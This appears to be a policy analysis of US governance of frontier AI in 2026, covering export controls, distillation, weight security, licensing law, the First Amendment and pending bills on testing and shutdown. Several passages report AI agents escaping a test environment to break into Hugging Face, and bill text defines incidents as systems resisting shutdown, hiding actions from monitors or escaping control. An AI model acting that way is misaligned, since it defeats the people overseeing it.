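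The exclusion treats a model that can write exploits much like a textbook. Since 2020, BIS has made an exception for files for making guns with a 3D printer or machine tool, which stay controlled even after someone posts them online. BIS could write a similar exception for dangerous weights, though developers would probably challenge it on free-speech grounds. The rule could deter new releases, but it couldn't undo earlier ones.

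Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one, because running a model takes hardware. An open-weight model with 750 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 750 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so six chips can hold the weights, and a single eight-chip server is enough to run one copy. Chip controls can't keep a determined group from using the model, but they can limit how many copies a country runs at once.

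Export controls still apply to whatever the developer hasn't published. If an American company fine-tunes an open-weight model to find software flaws and keeps the new weights private, sending those weights abroad is an export. Americans who knowingly help a foreign military intelligence service adapt an open model may also need a license for that help, even though the model is freely available.

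These measures do little about weights that a foreign company publishes. American officials can't take Moonshot's Kimi K3 off the internet, and anyone who wants to use it for an attack can do so without dealing with an American company. Officials can only make it harder for Moonshot to get the chips for its next model.

This weakens the case for restricting American open-weight models that are no better than the Chinese ones. Such a restriction would deny adversaries nothing and could push users in other countries toward Chinese models. The case is much stronger for a model well ahead of everything already available, though the government's early-access program wouldn't test such a model.

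### Distillation

To distill a closed model, a developer opens many accounts, sends prompts on the subjects it cares about and saves the answers. It throws out the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. Answers that show each step of a solution are especially useful, because the new model can learn the method as well as the result.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A company therefore can't stop distillation just by limiting how much each account can use. It also has to detect similar requests across thousands of accounts.

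On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Developers often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

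Chinese companies almost certainly distill American models, but people disagree about how much this explains their progress. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In July talks, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

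If each of those 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or 0.3 percent of a training set of 10 trillion. That is too little text to give a model most of its general knowledge. But developers use such answers late in training to teach particular skills, such as using software tools, and a small number of very good examples can improve those skills a lot.

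There is also some evidence of copying in the test results. GLM-5.2 did much worse on CAISI's private software test than on a familiar science exam, as one would expect if it had copied answers in popular subjects without gaining the same general ability. But training for well-known benchmarks or having less computing power could produce the same gap, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

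Distillation seems more likely to be one factor among several. Chinese laboratories have published original work on training models efficiently, and a company that only collected answers would still need skilled engineers and many chips to use them. The official's claim is also convenient for the US government, because it suggests that the chip controls would have worked if nobody had cheated. But if distillation accounts for even a third of the progress, detecting it may be a cheaper way to preserve the American lead than another round of chip rules.

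### Theft of weights

Distillation transfers only some of a model's abilities, but someone who steals the weights gets all of them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, provides the usual scale for rating protection against such theft. It defines five security levels by the kinds of attackers each should usually be able to stop.

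| Security level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | A few days and $1,000 |
| SL2 | One professional hacker | A few weeks and $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or a malicious insider | Ten experts, several months and $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading intelligence agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agency on one of its top priorities | 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

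A frontier model's weights are worth far more than $10 million to a rival government, so a developer at SL3 should expect to lose them if a capable intelligence agency seriously tries to steal them. SL5 would require expertise that private companies mostly lack, which is a good reason for the NSA to help them.

Because model weights are large files, a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves its servers. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte. At 100 megabits a second, a thief needs about 22 hours to copy them. If the developer limits suspicious outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second, the same theft takes three months, which gives its security staff much longer to notice. The limit is harder to apply on servers that answer millions of customers, because a thief can hide the data in the normal traffic.

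Federal policy doesn't require AI developers to reach any of these levels. Biden's reporting duty is gone. Morrison Foerster confirms that in November BIS removed the unenforced 2025 control on weights, including its storage requirements, from the control list. The NSA's help under Trump's June memorandum is optional. A California law requires large developers to publish their practices for securing unreleased weights but lets them decide how strong those practices should be.

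Under the January chip rule, a Chinese company that wants an H200 has to describe the physical security of its data center, and the American seller has to include that description in its license application. But an American company holding model weights that could help attack the power grid doesn't have to tell the federal government how it protects them.

Developers will probably spend less on preventing theft than the public would want, because much of the harm would fall on other people, even though the weights are among the developers' most valuable property. Strict security also slows research by limiting how many employees can work with the weights directly, so a company that adopted it alone would risk falling behind its competitors. These are good arguments for a legal minimum that applies to all developers, perhaps SL3 at first and SL4 for models above the NSA's classified threshold.

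### Have chip controls slowed Chinese developers?

The best evidence that export controls have limited China's access to computing power is the price of smuggled chips. In November 2026, sellers in China were openly offering servers with Nvidia's banned B300 chips for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). Buyers would have little reason to pay that much if they could easily get the same computing power from Chinese chips or a cloud provider. Chinese developers have also complained about the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

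At those prices, a billion dollars buys about 290 servers in China and around 1,600 in the United States. At the current growth rate of frontier training compute, a developer that can afford only a fifth as much compute would be roughly a year behind. The gap would be smaller for a company that also has Chinese chips, rented chips or older Nvidia chips bought legally.

The best evidence against the chip controls is how good Chinese models are. The United States began restricting advanced chips for China in October 2022. Almost four years later, GLM-5.2 roughly matched a four-month-old American model in CAISI's cyber assessment. That lag of about four months is short, and it matters more to someone defending a hospital from cyberattacks than the number of chips in China.

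Critics add that the controls have created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. James reports that domestic chips had captured that market by the time the H200 arrived. But Beijing's own limits on imports may have more to do with this than the US controls. Beijing may believe that Chinese companies no longer need a better foreign chip, or it may be willing to accept slower progress in AI for now to build up its own industry. In either case, letting Nvidia sell more wouldn't necessarily create the dependence on American technology that supporters of the sales have hoped for.

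Both sides have to guess what would have happened without the controls. If Chinese developers had been able to buy unlimited chips, they might have caught up completely, in which case a four-month gap would be a success for the controls. They might also have felt less pressure to make their training more efficient. The large estimates of smuggling don't clearly support either side. About 750,000 smuggled chips would be more than 40 times as many as a developer needs for a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations, which suggests that the controls were widely evaded. But those chips are spread over many companies, and most of them have to run models for customers as well as train new ones.

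Chip export controls have probably delayed China's best models by months and had a larger effect on how widely China can use them. Training a strong model takes one big run, which a government can prioritize even when chips are scarce. Running it for hundreds of millions of people, or having 10,000 agents search for software flaws at once, takes a large, constant supply of chips. A shortage therefore makes large-scale hacking more expensive, even if it doesn't prevent a few skilled teams from using a model nearly as good as the American ones.

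The November rule may provide better evidence, because it threatens the supply of rented chips from a known date. If Chinese developers depended heavily on renting, their new models should fall further behind during 2027, and the price of smuggled servers should rise. That price may already be rising. Downing put it at $2.8 million on November 9, ten days before the rule took effect, though this figure and the earlier price may be for different equipment. If the gap is still about four months after a year without easy rentals, it will be much harder to argue that a lack of chips is what holds Chinese developers back.

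## Export controls compared with a domestic license

Export controls restrict what goes abroad or to foreigners. A *domestic license* is government permission to develop or release a model inside the United States, even if every user is American. Congress has never required one for AI, so the right-hand column below describes what a licensing law would probably contain. The column draws partly on drug and aircraft approval, two of the precedents that *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers for AI.

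| | Export control under ECRA | Domestic license |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | A 2018 law on exports | A new law |
| Whom it binds | Exporters, or one company that gets a letter | Every developer of a covered model |
| Trigger | A transfer to a foreign place, person or use | Training or releasing the model |
| Burden of proof | The company has to persuade BIS | Congress chooses; for drugs, the company has to show safety |
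| Publicity | Rules are public, but letters are private | Public rules, though some evidence may stay secret |
| Speed | A letter takes effect at once | Weeks or months, unless the law adds emergency powers |
| Penalties | Fines, and up to 20 years in prison for willful violations | Congress chooses; usually fines and loss of the license |
| Court review | Very narrow | Ordinary review, unless Congress limits it |

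Export controls can stop a model much faster than a domestic license could. A letter can end access the same day, while BIS normally has 90 days to decide a company's application for an export license. A domestic license would delay a model before its release, but unless the law also had an emergency clause, officials could do little about a jailbreak found afterwards.

A letter also binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with an equally dangerous model can keep selling. According to Just Security, Commerce often follows its private letters to chip companies with a public rule for everyone, but it hasn't written such a rule for hosted models.

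The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they often are. Under a drug-style license, a model of uncertain danger stays off the market because its developer hasn't shown that it is safe. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, would put the burden on the government. A restriction would lapse unless independent testers confirmed the danger in time, so the same model would stay on sale. BIS's current practice is closer to a drug-style license, because it can impose a requirement by letter and leave the company to argue against it.

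### When foreign and American users look the same

An export control preserves Americans' access only if the provider can tell them apart from everyone else, which Anthropic couldn't do in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the company to cut off all users. They had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security.

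The evidence that officials used export law as a pretext for a domestic ban is suggestive at best. A pause would have affected Americans too, so officials were evidently willing to block Americans' access. But they may still have been worried mainly about foreign hackers, and Commerce restored American institutions' access to Mythos 5 first.

Identity checks would help, but checking a user's location isn't enough. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, and most driver's licenses don't prove citizenship, so a provider would need a document such as a passport, birth certificate or green card. If a service had 60 million American users and 70 percent of them were able and willing to upload one, the other 18 million would lose access even though the rule doesn't apply to them.

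Checks are easier for business customers. American employers already record whether new employees are citizens, permanent residents or other authorized workers, so a bank, for example, could limit access to a model to eligible staff. A company that builds the model into its own app would have to check its customers as well.

BIS could change the order to better protect Americans from being blocked. It can fine a company for an honest mistake, which gives providers a strong reason to block anyone they aren't sure about. Promising not to punish providers that follow a stated procedure would weaken that incentive, and so would narrowing the target. Blocking customers in China, or companies on a published list, requires checks on location and ownership that large developers already make to some extent, while blocking every foreigner requires checking everyone's nationality.

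### One model, several kinds of release

Suppose an American developer finishes a model that is very good at writing exploits.

| What the developer does | Export control | Domestic license |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the model internally | May cover foreign staff who handle the weights | Applies only if the law covers development |
| Sells hosted access to American citizens | Doesn't apply | Applies |
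| Sells hosted access to people in France | Disputed | Applies if the law covers foreign customers |
| Copies the weights to its server in Germany | Applies, but may not require a license | Depends on whether the law counts this as a release |
| Posts the weights online | Stops applying once they are public | Can apply only before they are posted |

Export controls do not cover an American criminal who uses a hosted model to attack an American hospital. This gap is the best reason for a domestic license, which would let officials require working safeguards for every customer.

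A license would be less useful for deciding which foreigners may use the model. Just Security raises the risk of a foreign user getting missile guidance code, which safeguards might prevent. But a general license to release the model wouldn't bar the developer from serving a Chinese military laboratory while letting it serve a French university. Export law already makes such distinctions, so a country with a domestic license would still need export law.

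Of the two instruments, only a license is designed to stop a developer from posting its model's weights. BIS deliberately left open weights out of its 2025 control because it judged that the "economic and social benefits" of publishing them outweighed the risks (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*). Neither instrument can stop a Chinese developer from publishing its own model, though a license could bar American companies from hosting it.

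Export controls and a domestic license can both miss harm that happens before a model is released. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in testing. Only a license that covered development and included containment rules would have applied to them.

### Does the United States already license models?

In an article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, even though no single one does. He argues that the administration now decides which standards a frontier model has to meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. By the time OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, it had seen the government punish Anthropic twice, first in the Pentagon dispute and then with the June order.

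Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that another administration might have done the same to Anthropic. But Conner objects to one person holding this power without disclosure or an appeal, and worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release.

Sources with quite different politics agree that the government is in effect requiring a license. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and adds that the administration itself didn't seem to know what a company had to do to satisfy it. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, describes the June order as the mandatory preclearance that Trump's executive order had disclaimed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because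 all three sources rely largely on the order to Anthropic and only two also cite OpenAI's limited release.

The administration replies that participation is voluntary and that companies decide when to release their models. This reply has some merit. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that large developers have their own reasons to join, since a partnership with the White House can protect them from smaller competitors. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published its own policy paper, and one of its executives told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations. OpenAI's cooperation three weeks later is therefore weak evidence that it acted out of fear.

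Other evidence is harder to reconcile with a voluntary system. The head of BIS told Congress that the agency had tools to restrict the models of companies that don't participate, and Axios reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

The clearest test would be a case in which a developer declined review of a covered model, released it anyway and suffered no penalty over the following months. No such case is publicly known. A refusal over a weak model wouldn't count, because officials have no reason to care about it. The absence of refusals is weak evidence, since companies might take part out of fear or because they see an advantage in it.

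If BIS restricted a model soon after its developer declined review, and cited no new danger, Conner would be right. The 28 messages about trusted partners that the White House is withholding could also help if they show whether officials were commenting on OpenAI's customers or approving them, and whether a company ever went ahead despite an objection.

For now, "informal veto" seems a better description than "license". The veto applies to closed models from a few leading developers, while open-weight models are outside the testing program. A real license would also give its holder some protection. A developer that met the published standard could release its model and go to court if officials refused. OpenAI's "green light" gave it no such right, and BIS could have restricted GPT-5.6 the next day. Developers therefore bear much of the burden of licensing without its legal protection. Atlantic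 Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* makes the related point that only legislation would bind the next administration as well as this one.

### What courts can review under ECRA

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to invite comments on new rules, and it lets courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or unlawful. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts nearly everything Commerce does under ECRA from both provisions. An earlier export law had the same exemption, which made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable", according to ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure.

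Section 4821 requires the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations. A letter to one company doesn't amend them, so Congress may learn of the letter from the news.

The main remaining challenge is an *ultra vires* claim, which is a claim that an agency acted outside its legal powers. Such claims are hard to win, as the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows. Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List for using forced labor. The company pointed out that ECRA's instructions for the list mention threats such as weapons and terrorism but not human rights.

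The court held that a challenger has to show three things:

- The law rules out ordinary review only by implication, not expressly.
- There is no other procedure for raising the claim.
- The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

The textile company failed on the third point. ECRA also lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the law, as long as nothing else prohibits it, and the court found this provision sufficient. The court was also more deferential because the case concerned foreign policy, and it compared ultra vires claims to a "Hail Mary pass". The Supreme Court repeated that comparison in a 2025 case about nuclear waste.

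This ruling weakens some of the best arguments against the June order. Critics say that answering a prompt isn't a "release" under BIS's regulations, but the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency's violation of its own regulations could support an ultra vires claim. Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS lacks power over hosted models. The textile company made a similar argument from a pending bill, and the court answered that an unenacted bill creates no clear command.

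A challenger would have a stronger argument under the statute. ECRA gives Commerce power over exports, which it defines to "include" sending an item abroad or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person. The catch-all clause allows actions that carry out the law, but that doesn't necessarily extend to redefining the law's central term. The government could answer that the word "include" means the list is not exhaustive.

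Teter (2026), in *Out of Control*, thinks the court misread ECRA and that judges could limit the ruling to human rights cases. Donohue (2026) finds that courts have become less willing to defer to the government on national security. Both points could help a challenger, but a trial judge in Washington would still have to follow the 2022 decision.

Companies can also raise constitutional claims or contest a penalty. Teter notes that civil penalties and suspensions of export privileges are subject to judicial review, but the clause cited for this comes from the part of the law on foreign boycotts. Even if courts can review these penalties, a developer would first have to break the order and risk prosecution. A claim that the government had taken its property would at best bring compensation, which would come too late to save a product.

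### Clear authority from Congress

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political importance. The power to license frontier models domestically would almost certainly qualify. Mark and Scher conclude that such a license would require a new statute, and Just Security expects courts to block a mandatory permit without a plausible statutory basis.

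It is less clear whether the major questions doctrine limits export controls on models. Rasser reports that Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June, relied on it. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, but *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) describes that decision as fractured and the doctrine's future as far from settled. The government has a better statute for export controls than it had for the tariffs, since ECRA is at least about exports and technology. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has also argued that the doctrine doesn't belong in national security cases.

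The major questions doctrine is also hard to reconcile with ultra vires review. Under the doctrine, a court asks whether Congress clearly gave the agency this power, so statutory silence favors the challenger. In an ultra vires case, silence favors the government because the court asks whether Congress clearly prohibited the action. Because ECRA is silent on hosted models, the outcome could depend on which question a judge asks first. Legion dropped its case before any judge had to choose.

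### Free speech and prior restraint

Even a clear statute would have to satisfy the First Amendment. Scholars disagree about whether it protects a model's weights, its outputs, or neither.

The closest precedents on model weights come from the 1990s, when the government required export licenses for encryption software. In *Bernstein*, a federal appeals panel found that the First Amendment protected source code because programmers use it to share ideas, but the panel did not extend this to object code. The ruling isn't binding today. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code because people don't discuss a model one parameter at a time. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) agrees that weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that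 a law can restrict weights because of what they do, regardless of what they express.

The digital-rights group EFF, which fought the encryption controls, sees the same danger in limits on access to AI. Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models are close to "pure speech". If so, the government would have to show a compelling reason for any restriction and use the least restrictive means. Most of these writers find the comparison with object code stronger, and it is hard to say what idea a trillion numerical weights express. But some researchers share their work by publishing weights, so a court might still protect publication.

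The case for protecting outputs is stronger, because people read them. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on the public's right to receive information and on the developer's editorial choices, which the Supreme Court discussed in *Moody v. NetChoice*. The newsletter Hyperdimensional reads the opinions in that case very differently and says almost every justice doubted that using AI tools counted as protected speech there. The law professor Peter Salib takes a middle position, arguing that there is no protected speech without a human speaker, but that rules on tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers, still have to meet a lower standard.

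If courts protect outputs as speech, a license becomes a *prior restraint*, a government restriction on speech before it happens. Courts almost never allow an outright ban on publication. Mark and Scher think classifying AI research would count as such a ban, so the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect courts to be more tolerant of a procedure for approving releases. Under *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, such a procedure needs a short deadline and a quick court decision, and the government must carry the burden of proof.

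The June order had no end date and left the company to apply for permission, and ECRA blocks most court review. The panel in *Bernstein* objected to similar features of the encryption rules. The exemption from most court review makes export controls convenient, but it could become their main constitutional weakness. A domestic license with deadlines and appeals would be easier to defend, even though it would restrict Americans more openly. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposes building these protections into any license for weights without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. That seems wise, because adding them is a small burden compared with losing the whole law.

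Identity checks could also raise a free speech problem. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Uploading a passport before reading a model's answers is a bigger obstacle. But the Court allowed age checks for pornographic websites in 2025, so it doesn't treat every such requirement as unconstitutional.

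Calling a system voluntary doesn't necessarily protect it from a free speech challenge either. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as unconstitutional censorship. If a model's answers are protected speech, a developer could argue that a request to delay a release is also censorship when an export order may follow. The government would reply that it was concerned about hacking rather than ideas, which is a much stronger justification than Rhode Island had.

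## Proposals to put testing and release powers into law

Congress could replace the government's informal veto over new models with written rules. Members of both parties have drafted bills to do this, but none had become law by early December 2026.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It relies mainly on outside auditors and would give the Commerce Department an emergency power to suspend models. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the only one of the three that would require government testing.

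| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for large companies | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from hosted AI systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
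| Testing | By the developer, with outside checks | None required | Classified government tests |
| Agency | Commerce | Homeland Security, through CISA | Energy |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, after a serious incident | Only if the developer doesn't take part in testing |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million a day and 10 years in prison for defying an order | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | At least $1 million a day, with no upper limit |
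| Appeals | Hearing at Commerce, then a federal court | Petition to Homeland Security; review by a federal appeals court | None specified |

### Which developers the bills would cover

The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power a developer uses for the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computing power used to train a stronger model that the developer distilled.

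Every developer above the threshold would have to publish a report on each new model by the day of release and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor each year to check that they did. Continuous outside assessment would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Because a company has to meet both the revenue and spending tests, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on research but had no revenue would be exempt from all the audits.

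Commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which seems backwards when the cost of a given level of ability is falling so quickly. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department could propose a broader or narrower definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

The dollar threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act is currently close to the compute threshold in the other bills. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 35 million chip-hours if each chip averages 8 × 10^14 operations a second. At $2.90 per chip-hour, that costs about $100 million. If the rental price halved, a developer could use twice as much compute before the law applied. Homeland Security could correct for this because it would have to update the definitions every year.

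The Kill Switch bill covers companies that offer hosted access, so it probably wouldn't apply to a developer that only posts weights for download. The other two bills also cover open-weight models, which would fill a large gap in the current testing program if officials acted before the weights were public.

### Who would test the models

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire *independent verification organizations* licensed by the Commerce Department, but it would not require a government test before release. A verifier would have access to the company's records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate. If the verifier recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to respond, and the verifier would then have 7 days to say whether the response was good enough.

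The verifier would decide what is adequate by asking whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year and could contribute to a disaster costing $500 billion. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 percent, the expected harm is $5 billion a year and the model passes. At 5 percent, the expected harm is $25 billion and it fails. Current tests aren't reliable enough to distinguish those two probabilities, so two honest verifiers could disagree about the same results.

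The company would choose its own verifier and presumably pay for it, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. Commerce could revoke the license of a verifier that approved inadequate safeguards, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry. But the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster. An injured person would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be needed to get enough organizations to accept the work, but this much would give verifiers less reason to be careful.

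Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once it had licensed the first verifier with room for a client, companies would have a year to hire one. If licensing took a few months, the assessments might not begin until almost two years after the bill became law.

The Risk Evaluation Act would start sooner, with an Energy Department testing program within 90 days. The department could demand a model's weights, code and training data, and its testers would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. A developer that didn't take part couldn't release a model. But the bill doesn't specify what counts as taking part, and it sets no deadline for finishing a test. If handing over the materials is enough, a developer could release a model even after a very bad test result. If the developer has to wait for the final report, a slow laboratory could delay the release indefinitely.

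The first reading is probably right, because the program's stated purpose is to give Congress data for future regulation. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system, which could include licensing. It would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization", for managing a system that surpasses humans in most areas and might escape their control. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

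A deadline would limit the delay, but the testing requirement would then be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release, but the developer may go ahead if CAISI doesn't finish in time. If CAISI could test 12 models a year and developers submitted 20, the other 8 could be released without a finished test.

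### When officials could stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer uses it only internally. The order could be limited to certain customers or uses. It would have to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order and any fix that would remove the danger. The procedure has five steps:

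1. Commerce gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. Commerce issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. Commerce has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. Commerce may issue a final order for 90 days, which it can renew if it finds that the danger still exists.
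5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington.

This is much fairer than the June letter to Anthropic, but a developer might wait a long time for court review. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so an identical order under this bill could begin and end without ordinary court review. The Secretary who issued the order would also choose the hearing officer. Congressional committees would receive every order within three days, but Commerce wouldn't have to publish the provisional ones.

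The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken for that reason. But officials could avoid this limit by giving a different reason. In June, Commerce cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and it might do so again. To close this loophole, Congress would have to limit export orders directly, for example by barring any that would foreseeably cut off American users.

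Homeland Security could use its power under the AI Kill Switch Act only after a "covered incident". Such incidents include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, escaping control, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The response could be to close some accounts or shut down the whole system, but it would have to be proportionate.

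A company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider its order. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, apparently without waiting for the department's decision. Companies would therefore get to court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but the order would have no expiration date.

The Kill Switch bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". That could include one of the summer's hacks, which Lieu has cited as the reason to pass the bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test. Homeland Security could argue that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI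 could answer that the attack was still part of "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Lieu and Moran could fix the ambiguity by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

The FRONTIER Act handles such escapes better because it requires developers to report loss of control, with no exception for testing. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, this requirement covers any model that breaks out of its sandbox, even if nobody is harmed.

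If Congress passed both bills as written, they could conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorizes a restriction for imminent catastrophic risk unless it refers expressly to the Act's emergency section. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such reference, so a company could argue that Homeland Security had lost its new power in the most serious cases. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence to either bill.

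### One cyber finding under two bills

Suppose one of the largest developers plans to release a hosted model in two weeks. The developer's outside verifier finds that the model can break into water utilities' control systems without human help, and that a simple jailbreak gets past the model's safeguards. Nobody has used the model for an attack yet.

| Day | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
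| 0 | The verifier judges the risk imminent and has 72 hours to tell Commerce | The finding comes from a test, so Homeland Security can't issue an order |
| 5 | Commerce issues a provisional order that bars the model from cybersecurity tasks | The developer continues preparing the release |
| 14 | The developer releases a restricted version | The developer may release the full model |
| 20 | The developer finishes a fix and asks Commerce to lift the order; Commerce has 14 days to answer | The full model remains on sale |
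| 50 | The provisional order ends, if Commerce hasn't lifted it or made it final | The full model remains on sale |
| 60 | The fixed model is available for all tasks | A criminal uses the jailbreak to damage pumps in several cities |

If the attack did $150 million in damage, it would probably count as a covered incident, and Homeland Security could shut the model down. If it did $60 million in damage, it probably wouldn't count unless enough people died or the model had also escaped control.

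The better outcome under the FRONTIER Act depends on the verifier calling the danger "imminent". If it called the danger serious but not imminent, it wouldn't have to refer the case to Commerce. The developer would only have to respond to the verifier's recommendations, and could release the full model on day 14 as planned. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department would describe the danger in a report, but a developer that had cooperated could probably still release the model.

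### Progress in Congress

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and it was still before two House committees in early September (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containing AI agents (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

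Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as Obernolte's bill. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had not advanced by June 2026, nine months after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Its main idea may continue in a larger package. A draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn includes an "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and an "Obligation to participate", the same terms Hawley and Blumenthal used.

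In June, the House Science Committee approved a more modest bill by Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill wouldn't give the center power over developers, but it would make it harder for a president to close the center or quietly change its role.

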